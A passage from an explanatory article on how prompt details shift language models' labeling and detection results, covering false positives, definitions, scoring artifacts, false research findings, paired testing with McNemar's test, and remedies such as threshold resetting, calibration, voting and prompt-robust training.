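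The researchers abandoned that conclusion in the revision. The drop was already suspicious, because the model's answers come from its last layer, and most of them were correct with fuller instructions. The drop disappeared when they switched to a probe that can handle curved boundaries between labels, so they now attribute it to the original linear probe. Results from the new probes show that short prompts also affect the model's internal representations, especially on multiple-choice questions.

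By this standard, the appliance maker's neutral prompt is already a full prompt, since it names the task and both permitted answers. The prompts in the code-review experiment were also full, yet asking for an explanation and a fix nearly tripled GPT-4o's false positives, so a lack of such basic instructions can't explain that increase.

Yang, Shi and colleagues report in *What Prompts Don't Say* that models inferred unstated requirements 41.1% of the time, but that prompts omitting requirements were twice as likely to do worse when the model or wording changed. Listing every requirement didn't reliably help, because requirements can conflict and models have a limited ability to follow instructions.

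### Codebooks as prompts

Social scientists who hire people to label texts usually give them a codebook with background, definitions and examples. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) turned three codebooks from economics experiments into prompts. One is for judging whether a chat message contains a promise or empty talk. The other two are for judging how many steps ahead a player is thinking, in a voting game and in a set of coordination games.

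They tested GPT 5.4, the smaller GPT 5.4-nano and two sizes of Qwen 3.5, using only messages that two human coders had labeled the same way. The table shows how often the largest and smallest of these models agreed with the coders.

| Model and prompt | Promises | Thinking ahead, voting | Thinking ahead, coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, one-line instructions | 73.2% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT 5.4, codebook without examples | 74.2% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
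| GPT 5.4, codebook with examples | 88.2% | 84.0% | 81.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 (9B), one-line instructions | 64.1% | 53.1% | 38.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 (9B), codebook without examples | 63.3% | 70.8% | 64.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 (9B), codebook with examples | 78.5% | 82.8% | 68.2% |

Agreement with human coders ranged from 68% to 88% across the four models. The study's headline figure for all four is 82–88%, but that is GPT 5.4's range.

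The codebook helped a lot when the categories were technical. "Level 2 thinking", for example, has a precise meaning in game theory that a one-line instruction can't convey. In the promise task, the definitions and background added only one point for GPT 5.4, since most people already know what a promise is, while 21 solved examples added another 14. This task is the closest to the appliance maker's because it has two possible answers and an everyday category.

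More information lowered agreement with the coders in one case. With reasoning turned on, GPT 5.4 agreed with them on 82.7% of the promise messages when given one-line instructions and on 73.0% when given the codebook without examples. Çelebi and Penczynski don't explain this drop.

In separate tests, they also padded the codebooks with 50–275% more words of relevant explanation or with matching amounts of irrelevant text. Neither kind of padding significantly changed GPT 5.4's accuracy. The raw codebook, which included payment instructions for the human coders, worked about as well as the cleaned version. Padding did affect smaller models, but the effects largely disappeared when the prompt included solved examples.

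This is the best evidence that a capable model with a detailed prompt can ignore irrelevant text. It doesn't settle whether such text adds false positives, because the study reports accuracy, which can stay the same even when false positives rise. The study also uses a strict significance test. If two prompts differed in correctness on 10% of the promise messages, accuracy would have to change by about 2.7 points to count as significant.

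Adding a sentence that named the kind of experiment, such as a "public goods game", raised GPT 5.4's accuracy by 2.9 points on promises and 3.6 on the coordination games, even when the prompt included the full codebook. Telling the model to act as an expert, which prompt guides often recommend, had no significant effect on its own.

Çelebi and Penczynski call their setting a best case. Their players wrote short messages under fixed rules, and the codebooks rest on formal theory. Complaints about toasters are messier, and a company's definition of "hazard" is probably much vaguer than an economist's definition of a reasoning level.

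### The same question in 2023's models

An older experiment gave much less consistent results. For *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) collected 362,928 labels from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Google's PaLM 2 and the small open model Falcon-7B. The models labeled toxic comments, the sentiment of film reviews, reactions to rumors and the angle of news headlines. The prompts varied in whether they included definitions, asked for an explanation, asked for a numerical score or were shortened.

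Adding definitions to the prompt raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 69.5% to 73.1% on toxicity and from 53.2% to 67.8% on news headlines. On toxicity, the definitions lowered PaLM 2's accuracy slightly and Falcon's from 31.4% to 24.2%. PaLM 2 gave a usable answer to 40% of the headlines without definitions and to fewer than 1% with them.

Asking for an explanation changed the labels. ChatGPT called 54% of the film reviews neutral when it had to explain its answer and 20% when it didn't, although only about 18% were neutral. Falcon called 92% of the comments toxic when it had to explain its answer and 78% when it didn't, although only 17% were toxic.

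Falcon's error rates can be roughly estimated from the label shares and accuracies that Atreja and colleagues report, assuming that its unusable answers were spread evenly. Recall rose from about 81% to 93%, and the FPR from about 78% to 91%. In both cases d′ is only a little above 0.1, so Falcon could hardly tell toxic comments from others and just flagged more comments overall. The prompt asked for a verdict on the first line and an explanation on the second, which suggests that asking for an explanation was enough to shift the verdict, as in the code reviews.

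These models are long out of date, and GPT 5.4's steadiness suggests that part of the problem has disappeared in newer models. Çelebi and Penczynski argue that most studies that find large wording effects used thin prompts or small models. This explanation fits Falcon well but fits the vulnerability experiment less well, because GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are neither small nor old, and a remark about delays still lowered their FPR by 15 to 19 points.

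### Detail that defines the category

The results are easier to reconcile if we separate text that defines the category from text that doesn't. Suppose the appliance maker adds "Count a message as a hazard report even if nobody was hurt." This line changes which answers are correct, because some messages about hot toasters that might not have counted before now do. It isn't a prompt detail in the sense used so far, and removing it would be a mistake. "Use common sense" and the honey line don't change the category.

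Whether a line defines the category depends on what the reader would otherwise assume. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, compares prompts that give category names alone, dictionary definitions, or definitions based on the collection. The collection's "budget" category includes check stubs and requests for campaign contributions. A dictionary definition of "budget" is nearly redundant, but a definition based on the collection can mention the check stubs, which a reader would not guess from the name.

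*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model's labels depend on the definition in its prompt. The researchers change only the definition, for example whether an election rally counts as a protest. They also reword each definition without changing its meaning. If a rival definition changes no more labels than a rewording does, the labels probably don't depend on the definition's meaning.

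Better accuracy alone does not show that a model applies a definition. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and Gupta (2026) gave each label the definition of another label in three collections of political texts. The models rarely followed the new definitions, apparently relying on what the label names usually mean. Extra training on labeled examples made them keep to the original meanings even more. Changing the labels on solved examples in the prompt did redirect their answers.

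This may be why examples helped much more than definitions on the promise task. A dozen correctly labeled borderline messages could help the appliance maker more than a page of explanation, but the mix of examples can also shift the threshold, as the older causal-reasoning experiments showed.

### When the model already has its own definition

A concept such as toxicity has usually appeared many times in a model's training data, and what the model learned from it limits how much a prompt can change its judgments. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested nine models on datasets of toxic and hateful comments from social media, games, news sites and forums. Each model judged the comments first with only the category's name, then with the dataset's official definition, four solved examples, or both, and also with automatically optimized prompts.

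When a model's first answer was right, the odds that its answer with definitions or examples was also right were 6.43 times as high as when the first was wrong. For instance, if the chance of a right second answer was 35% after a wrong first answer, it would be about 78% after a right one.

Added instructions and examples corrected only 34.8% of the original errors. The models had rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The added material corrected 51.8% of errors made at a confidence of 60–70, but 20.8% of those made above 90. In a separate test, three rounds of added examples, definitions and a request to reconsider corrected only 18.7% of errors.

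Some of the correlation between the model's first and second answers comes from the difficulty of the comments. A sarcastic insult is hard to judge under any prompt, so the answers would be correlated to some extent even if the first had no influence on the second. The human labelers may also have mislabeled some of the comments counted as errors, and adding a definition should not change the model's answers on those.

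The definitions also made many right answers wrong. The official definition changed about 113 answers in every 1,000 and raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. Since there are only two possible answers, it must have corrected about 65 and made about 48 wrong. Accuracy alone makes the definition's effect look much smaller than it was.

Casanova and colleagues then gave the models definitions from other collections. Compared with the original labels, the models flagged 7 to 12 percentage points too few comments with narrow definitions, which required an attack on someone's race, religion or similar trait. With broad definitions, such as one that covered any disruptive behavior in a game, they flagged 9 to 13 points too many.

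This was mainly a threshold shift. Average AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 0.868 with no definition and 0.849 with the mismatched definitions. If a broad definition had the same effect on the appliance maker's 10,000 messages, the 13-point increase would add 1,300 flags. Only 500 messages report a hazard, so at least 800 of those flags would be false positives.

Those flags would be mistakes only if the company wanted the narrower category. A model given a broader definition should flag more comments, and if that definition is wrong, the fault lies with whoever chose it. The models' average confidence did not reveal the mismatch, because it stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition they were given.

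Mishra and colleagues found that models rarely followed the definitions they received, but their experiment tested something different. Models seem to follow a definition more readily when it widens or narrows a familiar category than when it contradicts the label's name. If so, the appliance maker can move the boundary of "safety hazard" with a definition, but it shouldn't use that label for late deliveries.

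Casanova and colleagues suggest asking a model to explain the concept in its own words and comparing the explanation with the intended definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a collection's definition tended to label that collection more accurately (partial correlation 0.41, controlling for differences between collections). The check needs no labeled data, but a correlation of that size makes it a rough guide at best.

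### Scoring that mistakes right answers for wrong ones

Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. A scoring program written to match "B" may reject "The answer is the second option". Another common method compares the probabilities of the answer options and ignores what the model writes. This method causes the trouble seen with the short exam prompts. In both cases, rewording the prompt can lower the score without making the model's answer worse.

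One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 differently worded prompt templates, and scored the answers both with the usual methods and with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 (9B) scored from 25% to 90% with the usual method, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points with that method and 0.5 points with Gemini as the judge.

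The ranking of the models also became more consistent across templates. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order under every template. The last column comes from a separate check in which people marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark, using all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, usual scoring | Rank correlation, Gemini as judge | Questions with the same result on all 12 templates |
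|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

On MATH, the usual scoring program already recognized different ways of writing the same formula, so the judge made no difference. This supports the idea that bad scoring was the problem on ARC-Challenge.

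The last column supports a more limited conclusion than Hua and colleagues draw. Better scoring removes the false swings in accuracy, but many individual answers still change between right and wrong when the wording changes. Across all six benchmarks, human markers gave the same result with every template for 73% of the questions. For the other 27%, they judged the model right with some wordings and wrong with others. Average accuracy can stay steady while many individual answers change, as happened when Salinas and Morstatter added a space to their prompts.

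### Whether this reaches yes/no tasks

Hua and colleagues did not test yes/no tasks, and their templates reworded prompts rather than adding to them. Their argument applies only weakly to detection, because a "yes" or "no" is hard to misread. Scoring errors could explain GPT-4o's extra rejections in the code reviews only if a scoring program had misread 77 of 164 one-word verdicts, all in the same direction. The experiments on security remarks also required a fixed answer format.

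Measurement effects can affect results when the answers are free text. In the entity-matching experiments, any answer without the word "yes" counted as "no", so a prompt that led a model to write "They match" would have appeared to reduce its false positives. The safest approach is to count unclear answers separately and report how many there were with each prompt.

Scoring by probabilities can also mislead in a yes/no task. If an added line makes the model likely to begin with "Based on the message", both "yes" and "no" become improbable as first words, and the more probable of the two may not match the verdict the model would eventually write.

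Randomness matters more for detection than misreading does. Çelebi and Penczynski cite studies in which 8–12% of labels changed at least once when researchers ran the same prompt 30 to 50 times, even with settings meant to remove randomness. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's answers changed when Salinas and Morstatter added a space to the prompt, so randomness may have caused some of those changes. But randomness can't easily explain a large, consistent rise in false positives, because it should change answers in both directions.

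### People given the same instructions

People's answers also depend on how a question is worded, so it would be unfair to treat every shift in a model's answers as a flaw. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and five open models the same changes to their instructions for two tasks, rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion in it. Ten people judged each text with each version of the instructions, and each model judged it 100 times.

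The researchers measured how far the spread of answers moved from the spread under the original instructions. For people, they also tested whether the move was larger than chance would explain.

| Change to the instructions | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Different labels, such as a 7-point scale | Largest shifts | Significant shift in all three tests |
| Added definitions | Moderate shifts | Significant for offensiveness, not for emotion |
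| Request for a confidence score | Moderate shifts | Significant for offensiveness, not for emotion |
| Request for an explanation | Moderate shifts | Not significant (tested on emotion only) |
| Labels in a different order | Substantial shifts | Significant when reversed (offensiveness), not when shuffled (emotion) |
| Typos in the labels | Measurable shifts | Significant for emotion, not for offensiveness |
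| Labels in capitals | Measurable shifts | Not significant in either task |
| "Be careful with your answer" | Weak shifts | Significant for emotion, not for offensiveness |

New labels changed the answers of both people and models, unsurprisingly, since a 7-point scale is a different question from a choice of five labels. Li and colleagues conclude that typos and reversed labels affect people less than models, but in their tests people also reacted to reversed labels in one task and to misspelled labels in the other. Among the label changes, capital letters came closest to affecting only the models.

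The comparison is rough because there were only ten people per text, and groups that small differ quite a lot by chance alone. This probably explains why people's answers shifted more on average than the models' did (0.32 against 0.22 on the study's scale). People's shifts were about the same size whatever the change (standard deviation 0.03), while the models' shifts varied much more (standard deviation 0.14). A second group of ten people given the original instructions would have shown how large a shift to expect from chance.

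Of the prompt changes tested, "Be careful with your answer" is the closest to "use common sense", and it was the only one that affected people much more than models. The evidence is thin because the effect was only just significant in one of two tasks, and about one of the 18 tests would be significant by chance. Neither task had a yes/no answer, so the shift can't be translated into false positives. Still, telling human sorters to be careful would probably change their verdicts somewhat too.

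## False findings, and how to test and reduce the effect of a prompt detail

People usually count the labels, compare the counts between groups and act on the difference. If a prompt detail adds false positives in one group but not in the other, the comparison can show a difference that doesn't exist.

### Two products with the same hazard rate

Suppose the appliance maker wants to know whether its toasters cause more hazards than its kettles. It has 2,000 messages about each product, and 100 in each set (5%) actually report a hazard. An employee adds "There was a toaster recall last year" to the prompt. The model now flags more of the harmless toaster messages, while its answers about kettles stay the same.

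| | Kettles, either prompt | Toasters, neutral prompt | Toasters, added line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards flagged (of 100) | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| FPR | 20% | 20% | 26% |
| Harmless messages flagged (of 1,900) | 380 | 380 | 494 |
| Share of all messages flagged | 22.5% | 22.5% | 28.2% |

Toasters now seem more dangerous by 5.7 percentage points. A standard test for comparing two shares gives a p-value of about 0.00003, so the company would probably conclude that the difference is real. The model does flag the two products at different rates, but they cause hazards at the same rate.

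Collecting more messages makes this worse, because the margin of error shrinks while the false gap stays the same size. With only 200 messages per product, the same gap would have a p-value of about 0.19, and the company might have ignored it.

The share of messages that a model flags is recall × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate. If two groups have the same base rate and recall, the false gap is the difference in FPR times (1 − *b*), which here is 6 × 0.95 = 5.7 points.

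A detail that raises the FPR equally in both groups can hide a real difference between them, though it doesn't create a false one. When recall and FPR are the same in both groups, the measured difference equals the real difference times (recall − FPR). At a recall of 70% and an FPR of 20%, a real difference of 4 points is measured as 2 points. If the FPR rises to 35% and recall stays the same, the measured difference falls to 1.4 points, and the company may miss it.

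According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), a regression that uses model labels as the outcome gives unbiased estimates only if the labeling errors average zero for every combination of the variables that the researcher compares. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even labels with 95% accuracy can bias the results. For example, if two groups are the same size and all the errors are false positives in one group, they create a gap of 10 percentage points where none exists.

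### How often the conclusion changes

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions in social science. They took 37 labeling tasks from published studies, such as deciding whether a text is humorous or whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing. Eighteen models from the Llama 3, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families, all now old, labeled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

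The researchers then tested 2,361 comparisons between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each comparison once with human labels and once with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. A false finding is a difference that is statistically significant with the model's labels but not with the human labels.

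"No true difference" therefore means only that the human labels showed no significant difference. Some of these comparisons may involve real differences too small to detect.

#### Choosing the result on purpose

In 94.4% of the comparisons with no true difference, at least one tested combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, this fell to 69.7%. A dishonest researcher who could choose any of the 18 models could also have hidden 98.1% of the true differences and reversed 68.3% of them.

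These figures depend heavily on the number of attempts. Each task had at least 90 combinations of model and prompt, and 90 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false finding, would produce at least one about 99% of the time. The tests weren't independent, because all the models labeled the same texts. Perfect labels would have produced no false findings, so the result shows that the models' labels were unreliable enough to exploit. But it can't show how much prompt wording alone contributes, because the researcher in this scenario can also switch models.

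The blog post *Language Model Hacking* points to a study by Eddie Yang, Yaosheng Xu and colleagues that also found considerable room to produce a desired result. The usual defense against such cheating is preregistration, where researchers commit to their analysis before they see the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) explains that this works poorly with language models because a researcher can try many prompts on a released model in private and then preregister the one that worked. It proposes committing to an analysis that will use the next model.

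#### Getting it wrong by accident

An honest researcher picks one model and one prompt without knowing which result they will give. Baumann and colleagues estimated the risk by averaging over all the prompts they tested for each model.

| Source of the labels | False findings | True differences missed | True differences reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
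| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 32.7% | 45.8% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% |

Across all 18 models, the rate of false findings was between 26% and 33%. The study's better-known figure, a 31% to 50% risk of any wrong conclusion, is the average of the false-finding rate and the share of true differences that the labels missed or reversed.

Random labels produced few false findings because their errors were unrelated to the groups. Most of the models' false findings therefore probably came from errors that were more common in one group, as with the toasters. Borderline cases also contributed, with the rate of false findings approaching 70% when the human labels fell just short of statistical significance.

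The amount of detail in the prompt seemed to matter very little. In a regression that predicted wrong conclusions, the difference between brief and detailed prompts accounted for 0.01% of the explained variance. This doesn't show that an added line is harmless, because the regression estimated an average effect across many tasks. If a line created a false finding in one comparison and removed one in another, the two effects would cancel out. The regression also included label quality as a separate predictor, so any harm that a prompt does by making the labels worse would be attributed to label quality instead.

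### What human labels can correct

People can label a random sample of the texts themselves and use only those labels. With 100 human labels, Baumann and colleagues found a false-finding rate of about 10%, compared with 30% to 38% with uncorrected model labels. With 1,000 human labels, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion fell to about 20%.

Another option is to keep the model's labels and use human labels to estimate its errors. In the toaster example, people would label 100 random messages about each product and find that the model's flag rate exceeds the real hazard rate by about 23 percentage points for toasters and 17.5 for kettles. Subtracting these amounts gives a hazard rate of about 5% for both. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) demonstrates two software packages, ppi_py and dsl, for more refined corrections.

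Correction makes the answer less precise. With 100 human labels per product, each of the two corrections has a standard error of more than 4 points, so the company could easily miss a real difference of 5 points. Baumann and colleagues found the same tradeoff. One correction method reduced false findings to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, but such methods raised the rate of missed or reversed differences by up to 60 points.

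### A test for one prompt detail

The appliance maker may only want to know whether it's safe to add "Use common sense". It could find out like this:

1. Have people label 500 harmless messages and 500 hazard reports without seeing the model's verdicts. This mix doesn't have to match the real inbox, because neither FPR nor recall depends on the base rate.
2. Run the neutral prompt and the prompt with the added line on the same messages. Keep everything else the same, including the model version and the answer format.
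3. Run each prompt several times. Two runs of the neutral prompt show how many answers change without any change to the prompt.
4. Repeat the test with about five wordings of the line, such as "Apply common sense" and "Rely on your common sense". Include an unrelated line of similar length, to see whether any extra sentence has the same effect.
5. Report FPR and recall separately for each wording, and count unclear answers separately.

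The company should decide in advance which lines to test. If it tests 20 lines that have no effect, on average one will look significant at the usual 5% level. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* also recommends using several models, because a line may be harmless in one model but not in another.

If the company is comparing products, it should run the test separately on toasters and kettles. A line that raises the FPR by 5 points for both is a minor problem, but one that raises it by 10 points for toasters alone can create a false finding.

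### McNemar's test

Suppose the test gives these results for the 500 harmless messages:

| | Flagged with the added line | Not flagged with the added line |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged with the neutral prompt** | 85 | 15 |
| **Not flagged with the neutral prompt** | 40 | 360 |

The neutral prompt flags 100 of them (an FPR of 20%), and the added line raises this to 125 (25%). McNemar's test checks whether the rise could be chance, using only the 55 messages whose verdict changed. If the line had no overall effect, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. In 55 tosses, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 15 has a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

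For a quick calculation, square the difference between the two numbers and divide by their sum:

(40 − 15)² ÷ (40 + 15) = 625 ÷ 55 ≈ 11.4

Chance alone produces a result above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 11.4 is strong evidence that the line raised the FPR. If the 55 changed verdicts had split almost evenly, with 28 messages becoming flagged and 27 becoming unflagged, the result would be 0.02. With fewer than about 25 changed verdicts, the quick formula is unreliable, and it's better to calculate the coin-toss probability directly.

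A more familiar test, which treats the two FPRs as if they came from different sets of messages, gives a p-value of 0.058 for the same data. It would miss the effect at the usual 5% level because it doesn't account for most verdicts being the same with both prompts.

McNemar's test assumes that the messages are independent. Five runs on one message don't count as five messages, so the company should first reduce them to a single majority verdict. It should also remove near-copies of the same complaint.

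Here the FPR rose by 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 8 points. The p-value doesn't measure whether an increase of that size matters. If about 11% of verdicts change, as they did here, a test with 350 harmless messages has about an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift. Having the same chance of detecting a 2-point shift would take about 2,150 messages.

The company then does the same for the 500 hazard reports. Say the line makes the model catch 44 new ones and miss 16 that it caught before. Recall rises from 70% to 75.6%, and d′ stays at 1.37, so the line has lowered the model's threshold. In an inbox of 10,000 messages, the model would produce 475 more false positives and find 28 more hazards with the line than without it.

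If the model instead catches 21 new hazards but misses 19 it caught before, recall barely changes and d′ falls to 1.21, which suggests a loss of discrimination. McNemar's test can't check this because it covers only one group of messages at a time. One way to check is to resample both groups with replacement many times and see how much the change in d′ varies.

### Remedies and what researchers measured

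If the test shows that a line does harm, there are several ways to respond, which act at different points. Researchers have rarely measured how these methods affect false positives.

| Remedy | What it changes | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten the prompt | The text that the model reads | Similarity of the answers |
| Reset the threshold with labeled cases | How a score turns into a flag | False positives and recall |
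| Subtract the average score of each answer | How a score turns into a flag | Accuracy |
| Take a vote among several prompts | The final answer | Accuracy |
| Train on many wordings | The model itself | Overlap with the correct answer |

Jin and Chen's check, which runs the model's own fix, also lowered the FPR, but it works only for code.

#### Removing the detail

Deleting a harmful line requires no extra resources and brings the FPR back to that of the neutral prompt, but it doesn't fix the errors the model already makes with the neutral prompt.

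*Prompt Minimization* (Juston, Karim and colleagues, 2026) used language models to shorten whole prompts. It tested 60 AI-written prompts, averaging 128 words, on topics such as math, relationships and creative writing. The shortened prompts averaged 4% to 25% of the original length, depending on the method and model. Answers to the shortened prompts had an average similarity to the original answers of 0.88 to 0.90 on BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in two texts.

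It's hard to say how good that is without knowing how similar two answers to the same full prompt would be. The measure is also poorly suited to detection, because "This message reports a hazard" and "This message does not report a hazard" share almost all their words but are opposite verdicts. Juston and colleagues didn't measure accuracy or false positives.

Automatic shortening could also delete a line that defines the category, such as "Count a message as a hazard report even if nobody was hurt". It would be safer to remove one line at a time and run the paired test after each removal.

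#### Resetting the threshold

If the model gives a score or a probability, the company can keep the prompt and change the cutoff for a flag. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes such a case with models that check AI-written clinical notes. One prompt had the model score each note, and any note below 10 was flagged. On 174 real notes with nothing to find, the false-positive rate was 44.2%. Flagging only notes below 8 lowered it to 5.2%, with a recall of 32.2%.

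The same cutoff doesn't work for every product. The false positive rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three products that generated the notes, so each product needs its own set of labeled notes.

For another prompt, no cutoff reached the first prompt's recall with an FPR of about 5%. Flagging notes that scored below 7 gave a recall of 9.2% and an FPR of 1.1%, while flagging those below 9 gave an FPR of 49.4%.

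In the earlier example of the appliance maker, the neutral prompt had a recall of 70% and an FPR of 20%, and an added line raised the FPR to 35%. Suppose the company then raises the cutoff until the FPR is back at 20%.

| Effect of the added line | Recall and FPR before the reset | Recall and FPR after the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold (d′ stays at 1.37) | 84% / 35% | 70% / 20% |
| Worse discrimination (d′ falls to 0.91) | 70% / 35% | 53% / 20% |

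A threshold shift raises all the messages' scores by the same amount, so raising the cutoff by that amount undoes it. A loss of discrimination changes the order of the scores, so some harmless messages now score higher than some real hazard reports. Any cutoff high enough to exclude those messages also excludes the hazard reports that score below them. In the example, the company would miss about 86 more of its 500 hazards than with the neutral prompt.

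A single cutoff also can't fix the comparison between toasters and kettles, because it would lower the FPR for both products but leave a gap between them. The company would have to set a separate cutoff for each product, using labeled messages about both.

The number of false positives also depends on the cutoff. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, compares two rules for choosing one. The first maximizes recall minus FPR (the Youden index), and the second keeps the FPR at a chosen level, such as 1%. With a d′ of 1.37, the first rule would give the appliance maker a recall of about 75% and an FPR of 25%, or about 2,350 false positives in 10,000 messages. Limiting the FPR to 5% would reduce the false positives to 475, but recall would fall to 39%.

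Setting a strict FPR limit requires many labeled cases, because an FPR of 1% on 500 harmless messages is only five false positives. The method also requires usable scores, which some models don't provide. When they are available, calibration can correct for many of the differences between prompts, as it seems to have done in the medical summaries that Bedi and colleagues studied.

#### Calibrating without labels

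*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to make models less sensitive to formatting. It tests eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 52 tasks and measures the spread, which is the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats.

One of the methods, batch calibration, needs no labeled cases. It works on a batch of messages:

1. For each possible answer, average the model's log probability for that answer over all the messages.
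2. For each message, subtract these averages from the log probabilities of the answers.
3. Choose the answer with the highest result.

If an added line raises the log probability of "yes" by the same amount for every message, it raises the average by that amount too, so subtracting the average removes the effect exactly. Batch calibration reduced the spread for six of the eight models.

The method is poorly suited to detecting rare positives because subtracting the averages places the threshold at the average message. That threshold makes sense when about half the messages are positive. In the appliance maker's inbox, only 5% are hazard reports, so the average message looks almost like an average harmless one. With a d′ of 1.37, the model would find 90% of the hazards but also flag about 47% of the harmless messages, however the company worded its prompt.

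Consistent with this reasoning, batch calibration's performance fell most when one class made up 90% of the cases. Seleznyov and colleagues conclude that such methods need a reliable estimate of how common each class is. The company could still use the subtraction to cancel the effect of the added line, then use labeled messages to set a stricter cutoff.

#### Voting among prompts

For models whose probabilities are unavailable, Seleznyov and colleagues asked the same question in several formats and took the most common answer. They tested this on ten of the tasks.

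| Model | Accuracy, single format → vote | Average spread, single format → vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% → 62.5% | 3.2 → 1.8 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% → 74.2% | 4.5 → 2.8 points |

Voting reduced the spread in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Before voting, both large models were already much steadier than the small ones on the same tasks, where the average spread was 16 points for Llama 3.1 (8B) and 19 for Qwen2.5 (7B). But the large models' spread still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks.

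A vote cancels errors only when the prompts lead to different ones. If every version contains the line about a toaster recall, the answers will probably all lean toward "hazard", and so will the vote. The company would have to leave the line out of most versions, so it might as well delete it from all of them. Voting also multiplies the cost by the number of prompts. The experiment varied only the format and measured only accuracy, so the effect of voting on false positives is unknown.

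#### Training on many wordings

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer whatever the wording. Seleznyov and colleagues tried this by training a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA) on general instructions in several formats, and found it ineffective. *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (2025) reports that, for labeling columns in data tables, training with several prompt templates significantly narrowed the gap between prompts. The better result may come from training on the task itself, though the two studies also differ in other ways.

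Sadrieh studied how such training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that it learns. Each wording of an example leads to a slightly different adjustment. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, at least two wordings led to opposite adjustments to 57% of the parameters. Averaging the adjustments, as ordinary training does, reduced their size by about a fifth.

To avoid this, Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES combines the adjustments in three steps:

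1. For each wording, drop the smallest 20% of the adjustments.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining adjustments to see whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the adjustments with the same sign as the total.

For example, if three wordings would change one parameter by +3, +2 and −1, ordinary averaging gives +1.33. Prompt-TIES leaves out the −1 and averages the other two, which gives +2.5.

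On two small models, Prompt-TIES and a variant that drops adjustments at random roughly halved how much the score for a single example varied between wordings. This advantage disappeared on two models with 8 billion parameters, trained with LoRA. Sadrieh suspects that LoRA's adjustments can't be combined parameter by parameter.

In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared simpler training methods on the same four models. After training with each method, the gap between the best and worst prompts was still 40% to 57% of the model's performance. They favor training on one template at a time, although shuffling all the templates together mostly gave better results in the earlier thesis.

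Both works mainly measured how well the answers overlapped with the correct ones, not false positives. Greater consistency also doesn't guarantee fewer errors. Sadrieh examined six difficult questions closely. The model trained with Prompt-TIES gave consistent answers to four of them across all templates, but one of those answers was wrong. A detector using such a model could flag the same harmless message whatever the prompt, and a test that only counts changed verdicts would miss this false positive.
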